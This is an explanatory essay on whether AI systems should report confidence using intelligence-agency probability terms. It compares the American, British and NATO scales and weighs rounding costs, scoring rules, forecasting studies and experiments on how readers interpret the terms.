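# Intelligence probability language as a model for how AI systems report confidence

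## The standards and what they prescribe

Intelligence analysts work mostly on questions they can't settle, such as what a foreign government intends, what a building on a satellite photograph is for, or whether an army will cross a border. Officials who read their answers need to know how sure they are. In the United States, Britain and NATO, analysts express this with a short official list of words. When an American analyst writes that a coup is "likely", that means a probability between 55 and 80 percent. Such words and phrases are called estimative terms, and an official list that pairs them with ranges of probability is called a standard scale. Analysts can also give a separate rating of high, moderate or low for how well founded a judgment is.

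AI systems have a similar job. The language model behind a chat assistant gets some answers wrong, and the reader has to decide how far to rely on each one. The same is true of AI tools that sort reports or draft assessments for analysts. American intelligence officers have been arguing about how to word uncertainty since 1951, so the agencies' scales are an obvious model. Whether AI systems should adopt them depends a good deal on the details, which differ more between agencies than one might expect.

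### "Serious possibility"

The problem with probability words became apparent in an intelligence estimate about Yugoslavia. On 20 March 1951, the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for senior policymakers, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade the country that year. Its key sentence read that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility."

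Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that, a few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the estimate's most important reader, asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, and each had a somewhat different figure in mind. The lowest was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

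The reader had misunderstood the writers, who had never agreed among themselves on what "serious possibility" meant. The disagreement within the Board troubled Kent more. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and an interagency committee had given it a final review. All of them could accept the phrase, presumably because it didn't commit them to anything. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and Kent wondered how many of the others hid the same kind of disagreement.

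Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first chose eleven phrases and then attached odds to them. They dropped this scheme because the evidence behind an intelligence estimate rarely justified such fine grades, and readers could not have recovered the grades from the words. On the second try they started with the numbers and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" was 93 percent, give or take about 6; "probable" was 75, give or take 12; "chances about even" was 50, give or take 10; "probably not" was 30, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" was 7, give or take 5. The bands left gaps from 12 to 20 percent and from 60 to 63 percent. In a note to readers, Kent also put "unlikely" at about one chance in four, although it was a synonym for "probably not", whose band centers on 30 percent.

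Kent kept the word "possible" outside the five bands and reserved it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and on which the analyst can't put any odds. The two men's first rule was therefore that nobody may modify "possible". "Serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "just possible" all suggest odds without giving them, which Kent called fudging. The American, British and NATO scales now in use have no term for "we can't put odds on this". That seems a loss, and perhaps a bigger one for AI systems, because people can ask them about anything, including matters on which the model has no evidence.

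Kent also pointed out a problem with "we believe", which was on the list of accepted synonyms for "probable". Taken literally, "we believe it is likely" would mean multiplying 75 percent by 75 percent, which gives about 56 percent. Hardly anyone who writes the sentence means that. Kent ruled that "likely" states the probability and the verb before it adds only modesty. The ruling is still useful because chat assistants often write "I think it's likely that".

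Many colleagues laughed at the table or ignored it. Kent called those who argued back the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that in speculative matters a writer can get across only a general idea. They also argued that plenty of readers are poets too, and will take away a general impression however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent deplored this but accepted that it was true. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave some support to both camps. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, and much disagreement about other expressions. By then Kent had long given up hope of printing the table in the back of every estimate.

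### The official scales

The US intelligence agencies now have the common probability scale that Kent could not get. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets rules for all the agencies. James Clapper, then the Director, signed the directive on 2 January 2015, and it replaced a version from June 2007.

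Two technical amendments have followed, neither about probability. One strengthened the independence of ODNI's analytic ombuds, the official who takes complaints about biased or politicized analysis. Its signature is dated 21 January 2022, which must be wrong because the amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. The other amendment is undated and requires annual training in the standards. It probably stems from a similar requirement that the U.S. Congress included in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still shows ICD 203 as the directive of January 2015. A pending bill would write the directive into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

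ODNI divides the span from 1 to 99 percent into seven ranges and gives each range two terms, arranged in two rows. One row is built mostly on "likely" and the other on "probable". Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of these sets. ODNI strongly encourages them to stay within a single row, and any product that mixes rows must carry a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability. Otherwise, someone who reads "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may look for a difference that doesn't exist.

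Britain's equivalent is the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence, developed the original in the early 2000s, and the whole British assessment community now uses an updated form. The current text is *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) published on 24 March 2025. The Yardstick also has seven ranges, but it leaves gaps between them because, according to Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023), a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. British analysts have a little more freedom than American ones. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards*, issued the same day, says they should use the Yardstick and should state and explain the meaning of any other probability wording.

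NATO's scale has only five steps, with no gaps between them and one term for each. It appears in the ratification draft of *AJP-2.1*, part of the alliance's intelligence doctrine. The table below compares the scales, with Kent's "give or take" bands converted into ranges.

| Kent, 1964 | US, ICD 203 (first row / second row) | UK Probability Yardstick | NATO, AJP-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly not: 2–12% | almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely: below 10% |
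| no term | very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10 to about 20% | no separate term |
| probably not: 20–40% | unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25 to about 35% | unlikely: 10–40% |
| chances about even: 40–60% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40 to below 50% | even chance: 40–60% |
| probable: 63–87% | likely / probable: 55–80% | likely or probable: about 55 to about 75% | likely: 60–90% |
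| no term | very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80 to about 90% | no separate term |
| almost certain: 87–99% | almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95 to below 100% | highly likely: above 90% |

Suppose an analyst or a model puts the chance of a border clash at 42 percent. An American report would call the clash "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a NATO one would call it an "even chance". Each term is correct under its own rules, but a minister who saw only the American version would probably be less worried. Kent noticed this problem at 30 percent. He warned that if the event matters, a reader will take "improbable" as a good deal more negative than the writer intended, and the distortion is presumably worse at 42 percent.

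The British term "realistic possibility" modifies the word "possibility", which Kent wanted to forbid, yet it is on an official scale sixty years later. It does have numbers attached, and the lack of numbers was the real fault of "serious possibility". But the numbers are in the Yardstick, so a member of the public who read the phrase in one of Defence Intelligence's posts about the war in Ukraine would need to know that the Yardstick exists.

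The American and NATO scales both call a 78 percent probability "likely", but the British scale has no term for it, since "likely or probable" stops at about 75 percent and "highly likely" starts at about 80. The British scale has six such gaps, each five points wide, so they cover 30 of the 100 points if the edges are taken literally. An exactly even chance also falls in a gap, because "realistic possibility" ends just below 50 percent and the next term begins at about 55. The gaps may rarely matter to human analysts, because few people arrive at a number like 78 percent by judgment alone, but a program that computes probabilities will often produce numbers that fall in them. Since PHIA marks most of the edges as approximate, it is probably sensible to round to the nearer range, which would make 77 percent "likely" and 78 percent "highly likely". But that is a guess at what an analyst would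 do. PHIA gives no rule, so a programmer would have to write one.

The American scale has the opposite but less serious defect that neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". Here too, a program needs a rule for choosing between the terms. It also needs wording for probabilities under 1 percent or over 99 percent, which ODNI's terms don't cover.

A probability of 85 percent is "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the UK scale and "likely" on the NATO scale, where "likely" also covers 61 percent. "Highly likely" appears in neither row of the American scale. NATO does use it, but for probabilities above 90 percent, whereas on the British Yardstick it means about 80 to 90 percent. These ranges don't overlap, even though Britain is a member of NATO. The ranges for "highly unlikely" don't overlap either (about 10 to 20 percent in Britain,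 below 10 percent for NATO).

"Highly likely" is ordinary English that a chat assistant might write without any instruction. An American analyst who used it in a finished report would violate ICD 203, while a British reader would take it to mean 80 to 90 percent and a NATO staff officer would take it to mean more than 90 percent. An instruction telling an AI system to "use intelligence probability language" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

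### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event occurs. Analytic confidence is a rating of how sound the basis for that judgment is, and it isn't a probability. If a coin has been tossed ten thousand times and found fair, the likelihood of heads on the next toss is 50 percent, and confidence in that figure is high. In a leadership contest in a closed country, with two candidates and one doubtful source, the likelihood that the first candidate wins may also be 50 percent, but confidence is low, and a single good report could move the figure to 20 or 90 percent. PHIA's analysts choose the rating with the help of a set evaluation tool, and they can also use it to explain how susceptible a judgment is to change. NATO ties the rating closely to the evidence. Confidence is high for good information from several means of collection,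 moderate for evidence that is credible but lacks correlation or allows several interpretations, and low for information that is fragmentary or comes from dubious sources.

Confidence levels and degrees of likelihood are easy to confuse, so ODNI forbids analysts from combining them in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could remember only "high" or only "unlikely", or could average the two into something the analyst didn't mean. The analyst may instead write two sentences: "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment, because several independent sources report that the troops have gone home." Analysts may mix rows if they add a disclaimer, but a disclaimer doesn't exempt them from this rule.

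In everyday English, and in most research on language models, "confidence" means the probability that an answer is right. Intelligence agencies call this likelihood. An assistant that writes "I'm 90 percent confident" is stating a likelihood and giving no information about the basis for it. An intelligence officer could easily misread the sentence as a high confidence rating.

### What an AI confidence report is

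An AI confidence report is the part of an AI system's output that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. The likelihood it gives, in words or numbers, is the system's stated confidence. A minimal report might read, "The treaty entered into force in 1994. There is an 85 percent chance that this date is correct." A fuller report, on the agencies' model, would also give the basis, such as "This rests on one secondary source."

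The agencies ask for more than a probability term and a confidence rating. ODNI asks analysts to note what causes the uncertainty (such as old or missing information), how the judgment depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, what new signs would change it. PHIA asks for a judgment that events could prove wrong, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Of these, a chat assistant could most easily leave out the timeframe. Without one, "inflation will likely fall" can't be proved wrong, and a probability attached to it means very little.

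A model usually has an internal confidence as well as a stated one. Internal confidence is the probability that the model gives its own answer, and researchers have two main ways of measuring it. The first is to read the probabilities that the model computes for every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) at each step of its output. The second is to put the same question to the model many times and count the answers. If 17 of 20 runs produce the same answer, the internal confidence by this measure is 85 percent. Kent had no such measure for the Yugoslavia estimate and had to ask his colleagues what "serious possibility" meant. Researchers can at least compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, though the two may not match, and neither necessarily matches how often the model is right.

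The real test is how often the model is right, and it has two parts. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 70 percent of the claims given a 70 percent probability turn out true, and the same holds at every other level. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, since even in a well-calibrated system about three in ten of the 70 percent claims should turn out false.

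The other is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability that the system stated for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A system that answers 50 percent to every claim always scores 0.25.

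An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Three assistants each give a probability to the same five claims. The first three claims are true and the last two are false. The figures in brackets are the squared differences.

| Claim | Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 95% (0.0025) | 60% (0.16) | 99% (0.0001) |
| 2 | true | 85% (0.0225) | 60% (0.16) | 99% (0.0001) |
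| 3 | true | 78% (0.0484) | 60% (0.16) | 99% (0.0001) |
| 4 | false | 42% (0.1764) | 60% (0.36) | 99% (0.9801) |
| 5 | false | 10% (0.0100) | 60% (0.36) | 99% (0.9801) |
| Brier score | | 0.052 | 0.240 | 0.392 |

Assistant C is overconfident. It gave 99 percent to five claims, and only three were true, so its calibration and Brier score are both bad. Assistant B gave 60 percent to every claim, and 60 percent of them were true, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its probabilities are close to useless because they don't help a reader tell the true claims from the false ones, and its Brier score is barely better than that of someone who answers 50 percent every time. Assistant A scores much better because its probabilities average 62 percent, close to the actual 60, and tend to be high for true claims and low for false ones.

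Human analysts can protect themselves similarly to B, by never committing to anything. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong. Training or grading an AI system on calibration alone would still allow it to avoid those judgments.

Five claims are too few to judge a system's calibration. Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated and makes five independent claims at 70 percent. By chance alone, the share that turns out true has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 20 percentage points. With a hundred claims, this falls to about 5 points. These figures are for a single probability level, and a seven-term scale has seven levels to check.

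The Brier formula takes numbers, so anyone scoring an estimative term such as "likely" must first decide what number it stands for. The usual candidate is the middle of the term's range, which depends on the scale. The midpoint of "likely" is 67.5 percent on the American scale and 75 percent on NATO's. If the claim turns out true, the squared difference is 0.106 on the American scale and 0.063 on NATO's.

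## What is lost when a probability becomes one of seven terms

If an assistant computes a probability of 78 percent and prints "likely", a reader who knows the American scale can tell only that the number is between 55 and 80. This loss is small for most of the scale, but it can be serious for rare events that would do a lot of damage.

### The cost of rounding

Suppose a calibrated system gives a claim the probability p, and the reader acts as if the probability were q. With probability p the claim is true and the reader's squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise the claim is false and the squared error is q². The reader's expected Brier score is therefore

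p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the expected score of the sender's own number, and only more knowledge about the claim could lower it. The second term, (q − p)², is how much worse the expected score gets when q replaces p. If the system computed 78 percent and a reader takes "likely" at its midpoint of 67.5 percent, the expected score is worse by 0.105², or about 0.011.

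Most probabilities in the range lie closer to the midpoint than that. If every value in a range of width w is equally common, the squared distance from the midpoint averages w²/12, so a range twice as wide costs four times as much. The seven ranges of ODNI's scale come in four widths:

| Terms | Width of range | Average cost (w²/12) | Cost at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; almost certain | 4 points | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
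| roughly even chance | 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| very unlikely; very likely | 15 points | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| unlikely; likely | 25 points | 0.0052 | 0.0156 |

For probabilities spread evenly from 1 to 99 percent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.170. Rounding to ODNI's seven terms adds about 0.0033, which raises the score to 0.173 and makes it 2 percent worse. Four-fifths of the increase comes from "unlikely" and "likely", although they cover only half the scale. By the same method, rounding to NATO's five terms adds about 0.0053, and seven ranges of equal width would add about half as much as ODNI's.

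The midpoint of a range is the best reading only if the probabilities within the range average out to it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper on forecast scoring, shows that when every case in a bin must get the same forecast, the best score comes from forecasting the average outcome in that bin. If a system only ever wrote "likely" when it had computed 60 percent, the right reading would be 60 percent, and a reader who assumed 67.5 percent would increase the expected squared error by 0.0056 per forecast. A developer could work out these averages from a system's past answers, but an ordinary reader couldn't.

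Averages also hide what happens near a boundary. Probabilities of 79 and 81 percent are practically the same, but on the American scale they become "likely" and "very likely", whose midpoints are 20 points apart. Probabilities of 56 and 79 percent are both called "likely", so someone with ten leads marked "likely" and time to follow up three can't use the terms to choose among them.

All of this assumes that the reader takes the term to mean the midpoint of its range. Suppose the reader's number misses the midpoint by a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, unrelated to where the true probability lies in the range. The error adds its variance, 0.15² = 0.0225, to the score, almost seven times what rounding adds. The 15 points are an assumption, and only experiments on readers can supply the real figure. But misreading adds more than rounding once the standard deviation passes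 about 6 points, which is not a large error for somebody guessing what a word means.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where the error was certainly larger. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean favorable odds. Any reading above 50 percent would be off by more than 20 points, giving a squared error of more than 0.04, at least twelve times the average squared error from rounding.

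A developer with limited time should probably work on reducing the reader's error first. Replacing the seven terms with exact numbers can save at most 0.0033, while halving the reader's 15-point error would save 0.017.

### Rare events and costly mistakes

The Brier score weighs errors by their size in percentage points, but an error's effect on a decision often depends on more than its size. An aid agency with stores worth $10 million in a border town can move them for $200,000, or leave them and lose everything if fighting breaks out. Moving them is worth the cost if the probability of fighting is above 2 percent ($200,000 divided by $10 million).

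The expected loss from staying is $100,000 at 1 percent and $500,000 at 5 percent, so the agency should stay in the first case and move in the second. An American analyst would write "almost no chance" in both cases, so the agency can't tell from the report whether to move. Yet reading either probability as 3 percent adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score.

If the agency knows the scale and takes the term at its midpoint, it will always move the stores, which is the right policy given only the term. Assuming that probabilities between 1 and 5 percent are equally common, this policy costs the agency an average of $12,500 more per decision than knowing the exact probability would, because it sometimes moves the stores when the probability is too low to justify it. A manager who reads "almost no chance" as a polite "no" and never moves the stores loses an average of $112,500 per decision by the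 same comparison. The misreading again costs far more than the rounding, about nine times as much, but this time the rounding alone also costs a significant amount.

The lack of American terms below 1 percent and above 99 percent may be tolerable for forecasts of a coup or a border clash, since hardly anybody could defend an estimate of 0.2 percent. But someone who asks a chat assistant whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat needs to know whether the chance of a mistake is 1 in 25 or 1 in 100,000. The American scale would call the mushroom "almost certain" to be safe at 1 in 25, but has no term for 1 in 100,000. The British scale uses "almost certain" for both, although the risks differ by a factor of 4,000.

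The logarithmic score is more sensitive to this kind of error. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave 3 percent to an event that occurs scores ln 0.03, about −3.5. Scores closer to zero are better. Both this score and the Brier score are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Reporting 52 percent when the true probability is 50 percent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004, and so does reporting 3 percent when the true probability is 1 percent. But the first error worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.0008 and the second by 0.0092, more than eleven times as much.

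The Brier and logarithmic losses differ most when a reader takes "almost no chance" to mean zero. If the true probability is 3 percent, this misreading adds a negligible 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. But it makes the expected logarithmic loss infinite, because an event the reader considered impossible will eventually happen.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for a given relative error, such as an estimate three times too high, the squared-error penalty shrinks with the square of the true probability. Tripling 1 percent gives a penalty of 0.0004, and tripling 0.01 percent gives a ten-thousandth of that. The logarithmic penalty also shrinks, but only about in proportion to the probability. Parulekar and Liu study the chance that a language model produces a particular rare output, which can be as low as one in a billion.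 They built a score that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user set how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased one often did best when the penalties were about equal.

The aid agency is in much the same position. Rounding up a 2 percent probability of catastrophe is an easy precaution, but for a spam filter rounding up might just be a nuisance, so a single scale for every question can't be right for both.

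### What the forecasting tournament found

The formula gives how much is lost for an imaginary forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly over the scale. Real forecasters' probabilities are not, and critics of numerical probabilities doubt that the digits in them mean anything. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Their sample was 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each volunteer had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, and forecasts came an average of 76 days before the question closed.

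The forecasters had given numerical probabilities. The researchers scored each one, rounded it to the midpoint of a bin, and scored it again. They tried ODNI's seven ranges, seven bins of equal width (an older American scheme), three bins to imitate confidence levels, and two bins to imitate phrases like "we judge", which indicate only that something is more likely than not. Forecasts on the same question are far from independent, so the researchers averaged the scores for each question and treated the 380 questions as the sample. The table gives the mean percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

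| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | ODNI's seven ranges | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
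| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters, the people the project ranked in the top 2 percent each year, lost the most from rounding on every scale. This makes sense because their exact probabilities contained more information.

Rounding to ODNI's seven terms consistently made forecasts worse, as the study stresses. But for forecasters as a whole the loss was under 1 percent, which seems modest in exchange for a seven-term vocabulary. The case against using only two or three bins is much stronger, and it also applies to using "high confidence" in place of a probability, as the study suggests many analysts do.

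The very large percentages for superforecasters can mislead, because a few easy questions probably pulled the mean far above the median. For example, a forecast of 1 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounded to 3 percent, it scores 0.0009, which is 800 percent worse but still an excellent forecast.

ODNI's ranges did better on average than seven equal ranges because real forecasts cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which the researchers put in the outermost ranges, made up 19 percent of the data. ODNI's narrow ranges at the ends preserve more detail in forecasts there, but leave wide ranges for "unlikely" and "likely". If the probabilities had been evenly spread, ODNI's ranges would have done worse than equal ones.

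The researchers measured the loss from rounding in each of the seven equal bins. For superforecasters, rounding worsened the Brier score in every bin, by a median of 1 percent in the middle bin and 32 percent in the two outermost ones. Other forecasters lost little in the outermost bins. Across the whole sample, rounding improved the median Brier score in those bins by 0.5 percent and the median logarithmic score by 7.5 percent.

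If the sender is calibrated, replacing p with q can't improve the expected Brier score, because (q − p)² is never negative. If the sender is miscalibrated, it can. Let r be the fraction of claims given p that turn out true. Replacing p with q then changes the expected score by (q − r)² − (p − r)², which is negative, an improvement, whenever q is closer to r than p is. Many ordinary forecasters said 1 percent or zero too readily, so moving those forecasts to the midpoint of the bin, about 7 percent, improved their scores. A coarse scale can thus accidentally correct an overconfident system, but a deliberate correction would be much better because it would move the number all the way to r.

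The rounding exercise can establish only so much, because nobody in the tournament wrote "likely" or had to read it. Friedman and colleagues point out that they did not randomly assign people to use words or numbers, so the study can't show whether analysts think differently when they know they only have to choose a word. The questions were also all about the near future, whereas many questions people ask an assistant are about facts that are already settled.

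For each forecaster, the researchers found the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, well over the seven that the terms allow. Practice, an hour of training in probability, and working in a group were all associated with finer precision. When the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, education and numeracy made no measurable difference.

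### The precision of AI forecasts

Judged by accuracy, the best AI systems have moved toward the bottom of that table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions and also found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, beat every bot.

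If such systems can also distinguish probabilities as finely as superforecasters do, using ODNI's terms would make their forecasts perhaps 2 percent less accurate on a typical question, with a larger loss near the ends of the scale. But an accurate forecaster can be very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones without knowing whether 70 or 75 percent is the better number.

On half of the benchmark's questions, the forecasters see a price from a prediction market or a similar crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts and found none that demonstrably beat this price after a correction for testing so many at once. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries, some had between 40 and 67 percent of their forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus notes that this doesn't prove copying, but the last digit of such a forecast may well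 come from the market. In half of the market questions, the price was within 5 points of 0 or 100. Nearly all of those prices would become "almost no chance" or "almost certain" in ODNI's terms, so a test on these questions would mostly test the two outermost ranges.

Training on real outcomes gives better evidence that a model can produce usable numerical probabilities of its own. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding it with one of five proper scoring rules, and tested it on another 965. Before training, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 points, measured over ten bins. Training with the Brier score reduced this gap to 5.7 points, and training with the logarithmic score reduced it to 4.3. An average gap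 of 4 points is too large to justify reporting 71 rather than 72 percent, but it is small compared with the 25-point width of "likely". The trained models gave mostly low probabilities, however, so the average mostly reflects those and doesn't prove that the models are precise within the "likely" range.

The choice of reward affected the results even though honest reporting is the best strategy under all five scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the smallest calibration gap. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the small differences may be due to chance.

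A chat assistant asked how sure it is seems to use far fewer numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave multiple-choice and mathematics questions to six models current in early 2026 and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68 percent of the questions, and 79 percent of those answers were correct. By the formula above, reading these 100s as 97, the midpoint of "almost certain", would lower their expected Brier score by about 0.012, while reading them as 79 would lower it by 0.044.

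Dai and Wang also tested how the scale affected how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 1 meant full use of the available information. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 100, 0.95 from 0 to 20, 0.90 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 5. The 0–20 scale was best for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. That would suggest that six values are too few and that 101 are more than the models can use. Seven terms fall between the scales with six and eleven values, but the comparison is only approximate, because ODNI's ranges are narrowest near the top, where these models put most of their answers, and because choosing from a coarse scale is different from rounding an existing number.

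Correcting a bot's probabilities seems to matter more than how many terms the scale has. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that in one of them a standard statistical recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That is about five times as much as ODNI's terms worsen the score of a forecaster whose probabilities are evenly spread. In a fall 2025 tournament, 38 percent of the makers of winning bots capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum, and capping was associated with higher scores among the winners. A cap deliberately gives up precision near 0 and 100 percent. Reading every "almost certain" as 97 percent has a similar effect, so a scale of terms may help an uncorrected bot at the extremes, where it would hurt a superforecaster's accuracy the most.

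Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 rounding exercise on AI forecasts, although the data exist. Dominus used 423,396 forecasts that ForecastBench had published with their outcomes. A researcher could remove the forecasts that match a market price, round the rest to ODNI's midpoints, and score them again. Even a check on a single term would be informative, such as whether the events that a system put in the upper half of the 55 to 80 percent range happened more often than those it put in the lower half.

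## How readers interpret the terms

Rounding a probability to one of seven terms loses little information as long as readers take the term to mean roughly the middle of its range. Psychologists have tested whether they do. Usually, people read a sentence containing a term such as "likely" and say what probability they think the author had in mind. The researchers then measure reader agreement, the extent to which the answers fall within the term's range on the official scale. When readers see only the words, agreement is moderate at best. It improves considerably when the sentence includes the numerical range, but much less when the range appears anywhere else.

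### Four ways of showing the numbers

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of ODNI's scale. Its 924 participants were members of the public who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. A little over half were in Australia and 3 percent were in the United States. Each participant read eight sentences from published American intelligence reports, including one that said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. Each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared in two of the sentences. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the report's authors meant.

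The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. A control group saw only the terms. A second group could click a link to open ODNI's table, and a third could hover over a term to see its range in a small box. The fourth group saw the combined format, which prints the range beside the term in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each participant's range, from lowest to highest estimate, with ODNI's range. They divided the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and ODNI's range is 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent.

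In the control group the overlap averaged 32 percent. The link raised it to 39 percent, the mouse-over box to 40, and the combined format to 66.

The link and the box had little effect partly because many people didn't use them. Only 47 percent of the people with the link clicked it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences on average. In the mouse-over group, 46 percent said they had used the box, although the instructions pointed it out. But even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was only 44 percent for the link and 49 percent for the box. Participants who were better with numbers agreed more with the scale (a correlation of 0.25), while education made no detectable difference.

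How well the readers did depends heavily on how they are scored. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021), who work at Canada's defense research agency, reanalyzed the same data because they considered the original measure too harsh. An analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability is between 55 and 80 percent. A reader who takes this to mean 60 to 75 percent hasn't misunderstood anything, yet scores 60 percent on the original measure. Mandel and Irwin instead calculated the share of the reader's own range that lies inside ODNI's. The table applies both measures to four invented readers of "likely" and adds a simpler test, whether the reader's best estimate falls between 55 and 80 percent.

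| Lowest to highest estimate (best estimate) | Original overlap | Overlap in the reanalysis | Best estimate in range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–75% (70%) | 60% | 100% | yes |
| 70–70% (70%) | 0% | 100% | yes |
| 70–90% (85%) | 29% | 50% | no |
| 45–90% (70%) | 56% | 56% | yes |

The second reader, who takes "likely" to mean exactly 70 percent, scores zero on one measure and full marks on the other. Neither score seems quite right, because 70 percent is a sensible number to act on but is more precise than what the analyst said.

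Mandel and Irwin also discarded 190 answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest. Wintle and colleagues had kept these answers and put the estimates in the right order. The results by format were as follows.

| Format | Original overlap | Overlap in the reanalysis | Best estimates in range (original / reanalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% / 60% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% / 67% |
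| Mouse-over box | 40% | 60% | 65% / 68% |
| Combined format | 66% | 82% | 82% / 83% |

The combined format ranks first on every measure, 23 to 34 points ahead of words alone, so its lead doesn't depend on the scoring method. However, the reported level of agreement does depend on it. Using the same people's readings of the same sentences, a critic of the present system can cite 32 percent agreement among readers given only words, while a defender can cite 60 percent.

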